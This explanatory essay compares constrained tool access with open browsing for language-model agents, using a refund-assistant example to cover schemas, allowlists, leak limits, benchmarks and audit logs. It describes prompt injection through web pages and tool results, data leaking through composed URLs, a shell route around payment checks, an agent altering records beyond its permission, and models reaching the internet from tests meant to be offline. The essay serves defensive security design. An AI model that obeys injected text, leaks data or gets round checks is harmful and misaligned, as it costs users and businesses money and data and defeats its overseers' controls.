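# Constrained Tool Access and Open Web Browsing for Language Models: Comparing the Risks

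## How a language model acts through tools and through a browser

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot send an email, look up an order or open a web page. When a product built on a language model pays a bill, ordinary software around the model reads part of the model's output as a request and carries it out. Engineers usually call the model and that software together an agent.

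The developers of an agent choose what its model can act on. They can give the model a short list of tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a database lookup or a payment, that software runs when the model outputs a request. The model has constrained tool access if the list is fixed and the developers have limited in advance what each tool accepts and what it can do. In open browsing, the developers instead give the model a web browser and let it follow links, type, click and submit forms across the live web. Constrained access looks safer because an overseer can list what the system could do and check what it did. How far that holds depends on how the software carries out the model's requests.

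### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers whose parcels have gone missing. Its developers give the model two tools, `look_up_order(order_id)` and `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. This is an ordinary use of tools, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among its first examples. A customer writes that order 58213 never came.

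Along with the customer's message, the software puts a definition of each tool into the model's input. A definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a declared format that states which arguments exist and which values each may take. A schema can restrict some arguments more than others. For example, the weather tool in *Define tools*, a document from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts any text as a location but only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as a unit. Anthropic's interface writes the definitions into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that accompanies the conversation, and OpenAI's interface does much the same. The definitions therefore use up some of the model's limited input space, and developers pay for them like any other text. They also influence the model's behavior, and Anthropic rates detailed descriptions as by far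 the most important factor in how well tools work.

The model then writes a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call contains an identifier, the tool's name and an object with the arguments. Here the name would be `look_up_order` and the argument would be the number 58213. The order has not been looked up yet because, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."

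Next the software checks the call, including its format. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a strict mode for the format check. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this mode ensures that the tool's name comes from the supplied list and the arguments follow the schema. Without it, OpenAI promises only a best effort to follow the schema. A correctly formatted call can still be wrong, because order 58213 may belong to somebody else or 4,000 may be the wrong amount. The shop's own code has to catch those errors, though a developer can sometimes prevent them. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in anything the application already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the tool can be `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and the code supplies the order number.

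If the call passes, the software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input as text. Suppose the record shows that the order cost 40 euros and the carrier lost it, and includes a delivery note the customer typed at checkout. The model then calls `issue_refund` with 58213 and 40. The software makes the payment and returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer. The cycle repeats as long as the model's output contains calls, and one turn may contain several. The model receives the tools' schemas and results but never their code.

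Unlike the first call, the second has a side effect, a lasting change outside the conversation. A wrong lookup wastes a moment or, at worst, exposes a record, while a wrong refund costs money.

It also matters whose computer runs the function. The shop's code runs the two refund tools, so the shop can add any check between the call and the payment. Anthropic's web search, web fetch and code execution tools run on Anthropic's servers, in a loop that may make several searches before the developer's application receives anything. The developer gets a record of what ran, but usually only afterward.

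### The same loop with a browser

Now suppose that instead of building the two tools, the shop opens a browser, logs in to its order-management site as a member of staff, and lets the model operate the site. Companies have a practical reason to do this, since a lot of business software has no ready-made link to a language model. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser that the model can use to work in portals without such a link, fill in forms, and pull numbers off dashboards.

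A model uses a browser through the same loop, with different inputs and outputs. The model receives a view of the page as a screenshot or text. The text version often includes the accessibility tree, a structured listing of links, buttons and fields that browsers also supply to screen readers. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, every element in that listing has a tag, so the model can request a click on "ref_2" without finding the link in a picture. Where a page draws its contents as an image, the model gives pixel coordinates instead. The model then outputs a click, a keystroke or an address to open, and software performs the action in a real browser and returns a fresh view. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle with screenshots, and its actions are click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait and take a screenshot. Before these products, Nakano,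 Hilton and colleagues had given a model control of a text-only browser with a handful of commands in *WebGPT*.

To refund order 58213 this way, the model would click the search field, type the number, press Enter, read the page that loads, click the refund button, type 40 and confirm. With Anthropic's tool, it can send several of these steps in one turn. The software runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the model planned the later steps assuming the earlier ones would work.

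A browser is itself a set of tools with schemas. Anthropic's has 31 tools, four of which stay off until a developer enables them, including one that runs arbitrary JavaScript in the page. The two kinds of access differ in how much the schema determines what a call will do. `issue_refund` can only issue a refund, whereas `navigate` takes any web address, `type` takes any string, and the same left click may open a menu on one page and move money on another. OpenAI's current guide goes further and recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to drive the browser. The schema for that tool has a single text field called `code`, and one call can hold loops and conditions.

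The staff login also gives the browser session more access than the two-tool assistant, which can only read orders and pay refunds. The session can do whatever the employee can do on that site, which might include changing a delivery address or opening the records of customers who never wrote in. It can also leave the site unless somebody restricts its network access.

### Five kinds of access, from narrow to broad

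Several arrangements lie between the two-tool assistant and the staff browser, and one lies beyond the browser.

The refund assistant has narrow access, a set of fixed tools over internal data, but some systems are narrower still. OpenAI offers a mode called Decisions for applications where every allowed action and its complete arguments are known in advance. The model only picks from a list, such as "route to billing", "route to technical" and "review".

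A model can also search and read a cached web, using stored copies of pages without ever contacting the real sites. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, pages behind a login, pages that depend on scripts and addresses missing from the index may all be unavailable, and a copy may be old, with no guaranteed date on it. Cached browsing gives the customer control over outgoing traffic. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that no live request leaves its own network. However, a stored page can contain hostile instructions just as a live one can, as OpenAI itself warns.

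With read-only fetching, the software contacts live sites only to retrieve pages. This can still leak data, because whoever runs the site sees the address requested, and a model that can compose any address can put data in it. To limit this risk, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* fetches only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, and developers can restrict it to named domains. Anthropic says that some risk of leakage remains.

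A live browser that can submit forms lets the model affect other people's systems by making purchases, publishing posts, sending messages, or changing settings. It also gives the model access to any account the browser is logged in to.

Code execution with a network connection is the broadest of the five. A model with a command line can write and run new programs, so nobody can list its possible actions beforehand, and the network lets those programs reach other machines without a browser. Developers tend to treat the network connection as the main danger. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the cloud version of its coding agent Codex, says that the agent's internet access is off by default because of the risk of prompt injection, leaked code or secrets, and malware. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, takes similar precautions in its evaluation software.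 Its *Standard Tools* requires an isolated environment for shell commands, and its sample set-up for giving a model a whole desktop switches the network off unless the task needs it.

This order is by reach, which is only a rough guide to damage. The refund assistant has narrow reach but can still give away money, while a model reading cached pages can see much of the web but cannot change any of it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for the security setting that replaces live browsing with cached content, ranks connected apps by their risk of leaking data. The ranking depends on whether an action writes or only reads, whether the organisation trusts the app, and who can see the result. A tool that posts to a page strangers can read counts as high risk even if its schema is well defined.

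### MCP, allowlists, prompt injection and least privilege

Many tools now come from outside the company that uses them. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard that lets outside servers offer tools to a model. The server supplies the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, so text written by outsiders enters the model's input. MCP does not itself limit access. The plugin directory containing Anthropic's *Browser Use* lists one MCP server that looks up software documentation and another, from Microsoft, that gives the model a full browser.

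An allowlist is a list of the only network destinations or tools that a system may reach, and software blocks everything else. Examples are the domain restriction on Anthropic's fetch tool and the `members` setting in OpenAI's browser software, which a developer might use to expose only page reading, typing and clicking.

Prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's message and the contents of a web page all reach the model as the same kind of input, and nothing in the loop forces the model to obey only the first two. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* notes that web search and network calls increase exposure to prompt injection, since the model then processes text from sites and documentation as well as from the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows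 instructions it finds on a page even when they conflict with the user's, and it uses classifiers to flag such text in what the browser returns. Researchers measure the problem by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. The refund assistant needs to read the order under discussion, not the whole order database, and to refund at most what the customer paid. The rule is harder to apply in the browser version, because the permissions belong to an account designed for a human employee. For browser use, Anthropic advises creating a dedicated low-privilege account and having a person confirm any action that changes the account.

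### Three sources of harm

The first source is an attacker outside the conversation who uses prompt injection. If the model reads a web page about the carrier's delays, the attacker may have written part of that page. Constrained tools do not fully prevent this, because a tool's result can also contain text that a stranger wrote. For example, someone other than the customer may have filled in the delivery note in the order record.

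A malicious customer can attack without hidden text, by lying about the parcel or by trying to talk the model out of its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, group jailbreaking with prompt injection as attacks made through the prompt. Knowing who wrote the text is more useful for deciding what access to allow. The shop can identify its customer, limit what that customer's session may touch and close the account afterwards, but it can't do any of this to an unknown person who wrote a web page.

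The remaining source is the model's own mistaken or unauthorised conduct, with no adversary present. A model may write 400 where the record says 40. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that an error that would be a false statement in a chat becomes a wrong transaction or a corrupted database once the model has tools. Conduct is unauthorised when the model pursues its assigned task by means that nobody permitted, for instance by using the staff login to alter a record that blocks a refund.

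Safeguards cover these sources unequally. A classifier that scans pages for planted instructions helps against an outside attacker but not against a lying customer or a mistyped digit. A check in the payment code that rejects any refund above the price paid works whatever led the model to request the refund, provided that every refund has to pass that check. Even then, a customer who falsely reports a 40-euro parcel as lost may well get 40 euros, whether the model pays them through two tools or a browser.

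## What makes a tool constrained

A schema fixes the form of a call to `navigate` just as it does for `issue_refund`. Whether a tool is constrained depends on how much the schema rules out and on the code that checks and runs the call.

In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT call outside services, such as travel sites and online shops, through plugins. Each plugin came with a machine-readable description of its operations, and OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* that plugins could let models perform "safe, constrained actions" for users. Before the release, testers inside and outside the company attacked the system and found that, despite these descriptions, plugins without further safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails and bypass safety restrictions.

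### Three measures

Three properties indicate how constrained a tool is better than the presence of a schema does: how many different calls it accepts, how much information one call can carry to anyone outside the organisation that runs the agent, and the worst side effect a single call can have.

The first factor is the number of different calls a tool accepts. If the customer has 3 valid orders and `issue_refund` accepts any of the 10,000 amounts from 0.01 to 100.00 euros, the tool accepts 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 different calls. Such counts are easier to compare in bits, where n bits distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Since log₂ 30,000 is 14.9, the count for the refund tool is about 15 bits.

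That figure depends on the shop's code as well as the schema. The schema may only declare that `order_id` is a whole number and `amount` a number, which allows every order in the shop's history and any sum of money. The limit of 3 orders comes from the shop's code, which rejects other people's orders. A fair count therefore includes only the calls that pass every check, wherever the check is made. If the code also refuses to refund more than the price, the 40-euro order allows 4,000 amounts. If the code always refunds the full price and the model only picks the order, three calls remain, or 1.6 bits.

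The same arithmetic limits how much a call can leak. A sender choosing among N different calls can send at most log₂ N bits per call. A choice from an eight-option menu can therefore carry 3 bits, while a 200-character web address drawn from a 64-symbol alphabet can carry 1,200, or 6 per character. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so one such address can hold 22 card numbers if the sender encodes them efficiently. A model restricted to the eight-option menu would need 18 calls to send one card number. Bits add up over repeated calls, so the total leak also depends on how many calls the software allows.

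This is an upper limit, and it only applies if an outsider can see the arguments. `look_up_order` sends its argument to the shop's own database, so no information reaches an outsider. `issue_refund` can in principle carry those 15 bits to the customer, who sees which order the shop refunded and how much money arrived, though few developers would think of a refund as a message.

Bits don't measure how much harm a tool's side effects can do. One call to `issue_refund` can lose the shop at most 100 euros, or 40 if the code limits the refund to the price of the order. An eight-option menu would be far more dangerous if one option deleted the customer database, even though it accepts only 8 calls rather than 30,000. The worst effect matters more here than the typical one because an attacker who gains influence over the model will aim for something worse than the typical effect.

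### Five hard cases

Some common tools have very short schemas, often a single text field, and accept almost any input. The table assumes that addresses and search queries run to 200 characters, each drawn from a set of 64 symbols.

| Tool | Different calls | Information one call can carry to an outsider | Worst side effect of one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-option menu | 8 | 3 bits, if an outsider sees the choice | Whatever the worst option does |
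| `issue_refund` | 30,000 | About 15 bits, to the customer | 100 euros lost |
| `fetch(url)`, any address | About 10³⁶¹ | 1,200 bits, to whoever runs the site | Depends on the site |
| `run_sql(query)`, read-only account | Too many to list | None directly | An overloaded database |
| `run_sql(query)`, administrator's account | Too many to list | None directly | Loss of the whole database |
| `run_code(text)`, isolated, no network | Too many to list | None directly | Loss of temporary files |
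| `run_code(text)`, with network | Too many to list | No fixed limit | Anything the machine can reach |
| Search box over the shop's own documents | About 10³⁶¹ | None directly | None |
| Search box over the public web | About 10³⁶¹ | 1,200 bits, to the search company | Normally none |
| `send_email(to, subject, body)` | Too many to list | The whole message, to anyone | A message nobody can take back |

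`fetch` with any address, `run_code` with a network connection and `send_email` with any recipient all give the model open access, even though their calls follow a fixed format. In each case, the model's output determines what data is sent and who receives it, and the schema limits neither. `send_email` cannot read the web, so its access is open only for sending data out. The shop can easily narrow it by having its code always fill in the customer's stored address and limiting the model to a choice of eight prepared messages.

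`run_sql` takes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and its danger depends on the permissions of the database account it uses. The shop could create an account that can read only the current customer's orders. The tool would still accept too many different queries to list, but none of them could change a record or return another customer's address. With an administrator's account, a single call using the same one-field schema could delete every order. Some database systems also have functions that read files or open network connections, and a developer has to disable those before "none directly" is true.

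`run_code` is similar. The schema for OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter accepted any Python program the model wrote, so all the constraints came from the environment where the programs ran. That environment was isolated and firewalled, with temporary disk space, a cap on resources and no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful, but called it the right tradeoff to start with.

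A search tool and `fetch` both take free text, but they differ in who receives it. A query to a public search engine goes to one known company, whereas `fetch` sends its text to whichever site the address names. A query over the shop's own documents goes to no outside party. In 2023, OpenAI published a plugin for searching an organisation's own files. OpenAI reasoned that because the plugin had no external effects, the main risk was showing people documents they had no right to see.

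The number of possible calls is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a tool can do. An isolated code interpreter accepts vastly more calls than the refund tool and may be safer to run. The count matters because it affects whether someone can check every possible call in advance, which is feasible for 30,000 calls but not for 10³⁶¹.

### The dispute over read-only browsing

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave their WebGPT model ten commands. It could send a query to Bing, follow a numbered link, find text on the page, quote a passage, scroll down, scroll up, jump to the top, go back, and end the session in one of two ways. The software ignored any other output but still counted it against the maximum number of actions. The model could send out free text only through the Bing query. Choosing one of 64 links on a page could send out at most 6 bits of information.

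The WebGPT paper rated the risk from the model's live web access as very low because the model could only query Bing and follow links that already existed. It warned that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, would likely reinforce it once the model stumbled on it. The paper conceded that a capable enough system might escalate from querying and following links, but WebGPT seemed far from able to. It argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access, even during training, should rise with the model's capabilities, and it suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early.

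Critics replied that following a link can change things too. A browser normally loads a page with a GET request and usually submits changes with another type of request, such as POST. By convention, a GET request only retrieves data, but many websites ignore this, so opening a link may log somebody out, delete a file or ban a user. The critics pointed out that browsers used to load links before anyone clicked them, to save time, and began doing this less partly because of such accidents.

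The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on which account, if any, the agent is logged in to. A link that deletes a file normally works only for someone with permission to delete it, so an agent can destroy little without an account but a lot from inside a staff account. In either case, a developer who limits the agent to GET requests controls what it sends, but not what the site's code does in response.

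OpenAI kept the read-only approach for ChatGPT's browsing plugin in 2023. The plugin could make only GET requests, which ruled out submitting forms, and it ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI wrote that the limit "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks." Allowing only GET requests does not restrict the address, so a read-only browser that accepts any address can still send out 1,200 bits at a time.

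### Tools between the fixed list and the open web

Anthropic's web fetch tool accepts only addresses already in the conversation, which reduces how much information each fetch can carry. If the conversation contains 32 addresses, one fetch can carry 5 bits instead of 1,200. An outsider who wrote one of the earlier pages could have filled it with links, but 1,024 links would allow only 10 bits per fetch. The tool also has a setting that limits the number of fetches. With 1,024 links, a limit of five fetches and no new links coming in, the fetches can carry about 50 bits in total, slightly less than a card number.

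The software developer Simon Willison, in *Claude API*, examined the tool when it came out in September 2025. He judged that its refusal to fetch addresses the model composed was the most protective rule against common leaks. He also found a gap in the definition of "already present." Addresses in the user's message are accepted, and many applications paste outside material such as an email or a document into that message. Addresses in results from the application developer's own tools are accepted too, and strangers may have written parts of those results. Because the tool checks where in the conversation an address appeared rather than who put it there, it can accept an address that a stranger supplied.

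Willison considered a list of permitted domains a much stronger safeguard, provided that nobody can use any of them to pass data on, but he called this tricky to ensure. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a developer who turns on internet access can restrict it to GET and two other request types that normally only read data. But the default allowlist for software packages contained 71 domains when Willison looked at it in 2025, and he warned that any of them might offer a way to leak data.

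WebMCP is a proposal for websites to do the narrowing themselves. A site offers structured tools to the agent in a visitor's browser, so the agent can call `search` or `checkout` without working out which button does what. Microsoft and Google launched it in August 2025. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, describes pages that offer these tools as MCP servers whose tools run in the page itself. It also states that it is not an official web standard or on track to become one. Google's documentation for web developers, Chrome for Developers (2026), says a site can create the tools by writing them in JavaScript or by adding labels to an ordinary web form.

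Use of the proposal is growing. Chrome's developers planned a public trial in versions 149 to 156 and, in *Intent to Experiment*, estimated a full release in version 157. According to Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP*, it has been on by default in every Shopify shop since 5 August 2026. In October 2026, the only consumer agents that supported it natively were ChatGPT and Codex, not Claude or Gemini.

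A constrained tool can still have fields that accept any text. In *WebMCP*, a Google Chrome Labs demonstration of structured tools, an agent booking an appointment chooses from three tools instead of interpreting about 40 page elements. One of the tools, `bookSlot`, takes a date, a time, a name and an email address. Its schema requires the date and the email address to be in the right format, but accepts any text for the time and the name.

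A site can attach hints about a tool's side effects. Chrome for Developers (2026) asks sites to mark tools that change nothing as read-only, and tools that transfer money or do something irreversible as consequential, so that the browser or agent can ask the user to confirm. These hints come close to publishing a tool's worst side effect, but the site writes them itself, so a dishonest site can write false ones. Chrome for Developers (2026) also advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly state otherwise. This caution matters because the tools can run inside the user's logged-in session.

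WebMCP also lacks a list of tools fixed in advance. An agent must visit a site to find out whether it offers tools, so the developer can't know beforehand which tools the model will get. An agent that may visit any site and call any tool it finds there still has open browsing, even though its calls are more structured. The developer can constrain its access by restricting which sites it may visit. Google recommends allowing only sites relevant to the task.

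### What narrowing costs in usefulness

How much usefulness a developer gives up by limiting a model to a narrow set of tools depends mainly on how much of the work those tools cover.

In an early study, *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared three agents built on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. They used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, the shop's administration pages, a map, a Reddit-style forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. An agent that could only browse completed 14.8 percent of the tasks. Another used the sites' application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data with a site directly, and completed 29.2 percent. A hybrid agent that could choose either method at each step completed 38.9 percent.

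The API agent's advantage over the browsing agent was larger where the APIs were better. On GitLab, which has 988 API operations and good documentation, the API agent succeeded on 43.9 percent of tasks and the browsing agent on 12.8 percent. On the shop's administration pages, the API agent did slightly worse, with 20.3 percent against the browsing agent's 22.0 percent. The forum initially had only 18 API operations, and the API agent completed 9.4 percent of the tasks there. After the researchers added 13 more operations, including one for voting on posts, it completed 18.9 percent. In a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers found that half were impossible through APIs alone. For example, one task was to delete a product's negative reviews, but the shop had no API operation for deleting them.

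However, the API agent was not constrained in any useful sense. It made its calls by writing and running Python programs, so it had `run_code` with a connection to the test sites. Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains from interfaces built for machines, but not what it loses from being limited.

In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) of the University of Mannheim compared agents that use tools with fixed operations to agents that browse web pages. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and gave the agents 91 tasks, from finding a particular processor to completing a purchase. One type of agent browsed the shops' pages. The other three used, respectively, MCP tools, a search index of pages collected beforehand, and NLWeb, an interface that answers ordinary-language questions with structured data. All three had dedicated functions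 for filling the cart and checking out. Each type of agent ran on the same four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The browsing agents fully completed 57 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 62 percent for agents using MCP and 68 percent for those using the search index. They also took 291 seconds per task, while the others took 50 to 62, and used far more text. On searches for a specific product, the browsing agents had an F1 score of 0.77, and the others scored 0.90 to 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous products. On vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard for working remotely, the scores were similar, at 0.63 for browsing, 0.59 for MCP, 0.61 for the search index and 0.66 for NLWeb.

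Narrow tools therefore did not hinder these agents on well-defined tasks and even helped them. But the conditions were favourable, because the shops had functions for everything the tasks required. The refund assistant is in the same position, because it only looks up orders and pays refunds. An assistant that has to deal with whatever a user brings up faces work closer to the half of WebArena tasks that no API could solve.

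Studies of tools for browsing agents had also produced contradictory findings. The paper on SkillWeaver, a system in which a model writes its own tools for a website, concluded that weaker models benefit more from tools. The paper on WALT, a similar system, concluded the opposite. Each paper tested few models, with tools from a single source. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested both systems and the hybrid agent of Song and colleagues with the same five models. The hybrid agent's tools are APIs that people built. Each table cell gives the percentage of WebArena tasks completed without tools and then with them.

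| Model | Hybrid agent (APIs built by people) | WALT (tools made by GPT-5-mini) | SkillWeaver (tools made by GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |

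APIs built by people helped every model, by 12 to 20 percentage points. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the APIs' reliability and coverage. Tools written by a model helped reliably only when the model using them was clearly weaker than the one that wrote them, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with both sets of model-written tools. The hybrid agent used at least one tool on 89 percent of tasks and combined two or more on about half of all tasks. Many of SkillWeaver's tools packed a long, specific procedure into one call, and a large share of them were never used in the test.

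GPT-5 completed 52.9 percent of the tasks with WALT's browser and no tools, compared with 49.9 percent in the hybrid agent with all its APIs. The comparison is loose because the two systems give the model different views of a page, but it suggests that part of the benefit of tools in older studies came from weak browsing baselines.

Tools also add overhead. The hybrid agent had an average of 437 tools per site, and reading about them and choosing among them took so much text and so many extra steps that the agent was less efficient with tools than without them. A developer who keeps the list short for safety avoids most of that overhead.

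Lou and colleagues recommend using tools for fixed, repeatable operations and leaving everything that needs judgement to the agent in the browser. This is sensible advice for completing more tasks, but it doesn't constrain the agents, which kept their browsers in all three systems when they received tools. An agent with 437 well-designed tools and one unrestricted `navigate` can still reach any site on the web and send it 1,200 bits.

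## Why fixed-format calls are easier to audit, and where the argument fails

An audit checks whether the actions a system could take, or has already taken, comply with stated rules. The argument that fixed-format tools make this easier has four premises:

- Before deployment, somebody can list every action the system could take.
- Every action passes one point where software can record it or refuse it.
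- The record shows what the system did.
- An action's effect depends on the call and not on a page that may change.

If all four conditions hold, an auditor can check the list against the rules in advance and the record against the rules afterwards, without having to predict or explain the model's behavior.

The idea of a single checkpoint comes from computer security. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks programs' attempts to use data or devices. It should be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed checking every access as a design principle, which they called complete mediation. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the principle as "Every access to every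 object must be checked for authority" and calls it the core of access control today.

In an agent, the software between the model and the tools can perform this check. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) calls that software the interpreter and stresses that it is an ordinary deterministic program. A developer can therefore test the check like any other code, and for two refund tools it may be only a few dozen lines long.

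The software that drives a browser handles every click, so a browser has a checkpoint too. But the software can refuse a click that pays a refund only if it can identify what that click does.

### A rule, a bound and a log

Suppose the shop lets its two-tool assistant refund only orders that belong to the logged-in customer, with illustrative limits of 100 euros per refund and five refunds a day across all customers. The shop's code checks each request against these rules before any money moves.

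The shop can then lose at most 5 × 100 = 500 euros a day through the assistant. This limit holds whatever the model does, even if it misreads a number, a customer lies, or a stranger's text steers every call.

The bound depends on the exact wording of the limit and on the code. If the limit of five applied to each customer separately, the bound would be 500 euros times the number of customers. Because the count restarts at midnight, somebody could take 500 euros just before then and 500 more just after. The code must also count and pay in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together, it could check both while the count was still four, and the shop would pay six refunds.

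Here is an invented log for one day:

| Time | Customer | Order | Order belongs to | Amount (euros) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | 301 | 58213 | 301 | 40 | Paid |
| 10:05 | 417 | 58377 | 417 | 400 | Refused, over 100 euros |
| 10:06 | 417 | 58377 | 417 | 40 | Paid |
| 11:48 | 522 | 58102 | 309 | 65 | Refused, another customer's order |
| 14:20 | 522 | 58440 | 522 | 85 | Paid |
| 15:31 | 608 | 58391 | 608 | 100 | Paid |
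| 16:02 | 301 | 58213 | 301 | 40 | Paid |
| 17:45 | 733 | 58460 | 733 | 25 | Refused, sixth refund of the day |

An auditor can check this by eye, or with a few lines of code if there are a million rows. The shop paid five refunds totaling 305 euros, each to the order's owner and none above 100 euros. The refused calls are also useful. At 11:48 somebody requested a refund on another customer's order, which may have been a typing error or attempted fraud.

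The log also shows that the rule was incomplete. The assistant refunded order 58213 twice because the shop forgot to limit each order to one refund. After adding that limit, the shop can run the old log through the new rule and see that the code would have blocked the 16:02 request and customer 733 would have received 25 euros. Adam and colleagues similarly saved the messages from several agent sessions and replayed them under different protections, so that changes in the model's behavior could not affect the comparison. Replay is less informative after the first changed decision, because a model that received a refusal might have done something else next.

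### The same refunds through a browser

If the assistant had paid the 09:12 refund through the staff website, the log might look like this, again with invented details:

| Recorded action | What the auditor has to find out elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Click `ref_12` | Which field had that tag at 09:12 |
| Type "58213" | Whether the field expected an order or a customer number |
| Press Enter | Which record the site opened |
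| Click `ref_31` | Whether the button started a refund or a replacement |
| Type "40" | Whether the site read this as euros or as a percentage |
| Click `ref_8` | Whether the site accepted the request |

An auditor can answer most of these questions from screenshots if the software saved one after each step. But a person or another model has to interpret the screenshots, and each shows only the visible part of the page. Reopening the page doesn't always settle a doubtful case, because the site's owner may have moved the button or changed what it does.

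It is even harder to prove from a browser log that something did not happen. An auditor can confirm from the tool log that the assistant paid no more than five refunds by counting the refund rows. With the browser log, the auditor has to check every click that day for refunds, then do the same for address changes and everything else the staff account can do.

If the shop controls the website, an auditor can check a browsing model's refunds without reading its clicks. The site's server stores each refund with an order number and an amount, and it could enforce the same three limits. The auditor is then checking fixed-format requests again, but at the server. On another company's site, the shop has neither the server's records nor any say over its limits.

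The server's records also have to distinguish the agent from the staff. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and therefore as the system's unit of accountability. If an agent uses an employee's login, the two are the same principal, and the auditor cannot tell which of them issued a refund. Giving the agent its own account solves this problem.

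### Free text and second routes

A test program can try all 30,000 possible `issue_refund` calls, so somebody can list every action the tool allows. That isn't possible for tools that take free text.

The developer may still be able to list the effects, as with a database account that can only read one customer's orders. Listing what is allowed also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the developer leaves out something the assistant needs, the software refuses a legitimate call and somebody complains. If the developer instead lists what is forbidden and forgets an entry, the action goes through and perhaps nobody notices. Neither method helps much with the body of an email, where the harm may lie in the meaning of a sentence. For tools that send such text, the shop has to prepare it in advance or have someone read it.

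A second route to the same effect weakens the argument more, because it removes the bound. Suppose the shop adds a shell, a command line where the model can run programs, so that the assistant can calculate delivery dates. If the machine also holds the password for the payment service, a program written by the model could send a payment request directly. None of the three checks would run, and the log would contain the program's text but no row for a refund. The shop could then lose more than 500 euros a day, even though the code of `issue_refund` had not changed.

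The usual remedy is to put the check closer to the payment. If only the checking code knows the password, or the payment service enforces the limits, access to a shell doesn't help the model get around the check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends similar precautions to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model, the access keys should stay outside the environment, and the tester should verify all this before every evaluation. Anthropic wrote this after several of its models had reached the internet from tests that were meant to be offline, and admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

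A checkpoint can also fail because someone exempts part of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case involving conversations rather than tool calls. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the affected exchanges without searching the raw transcripts. If logging had run separately, someone might have noticed the missing blocks sooner.

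### Tools whose code does more than their description

A log of calls can be accurate and still omit part of what happened. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description says that it writes text to a file. The code does this, but first it sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. For someone working on a company's confidential software, that may already be a leak. The agent's log would contain a correct call and a confirmation, but not the transmission. This can happen without bad faith, because descriptions go out of date.

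The shop wrote its two tools and can read their code. Reading the code of tools from outside suppliers, such as those offered over MCP, takes a lot of work, and may be impossible if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The Brown researchers propose using a program to analyse a tool's code without running it. The analyser follows every path the code could take, notes each operation that touches a file or the network, and produces a short summary that they call a synopsis. For the file tool, the synopsis would show that the text can affect both a file and a network connection. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy and blocks the call if they conflict.

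Because the analysis covers every possible run, it cannot distinguish a call that will write to the project folder from one that will overwrite a system file. Used alone, it would have to reject both. The researchers therefore also ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file or destination when the operation runs. The analyser then confirms that the developer wrapped every one.

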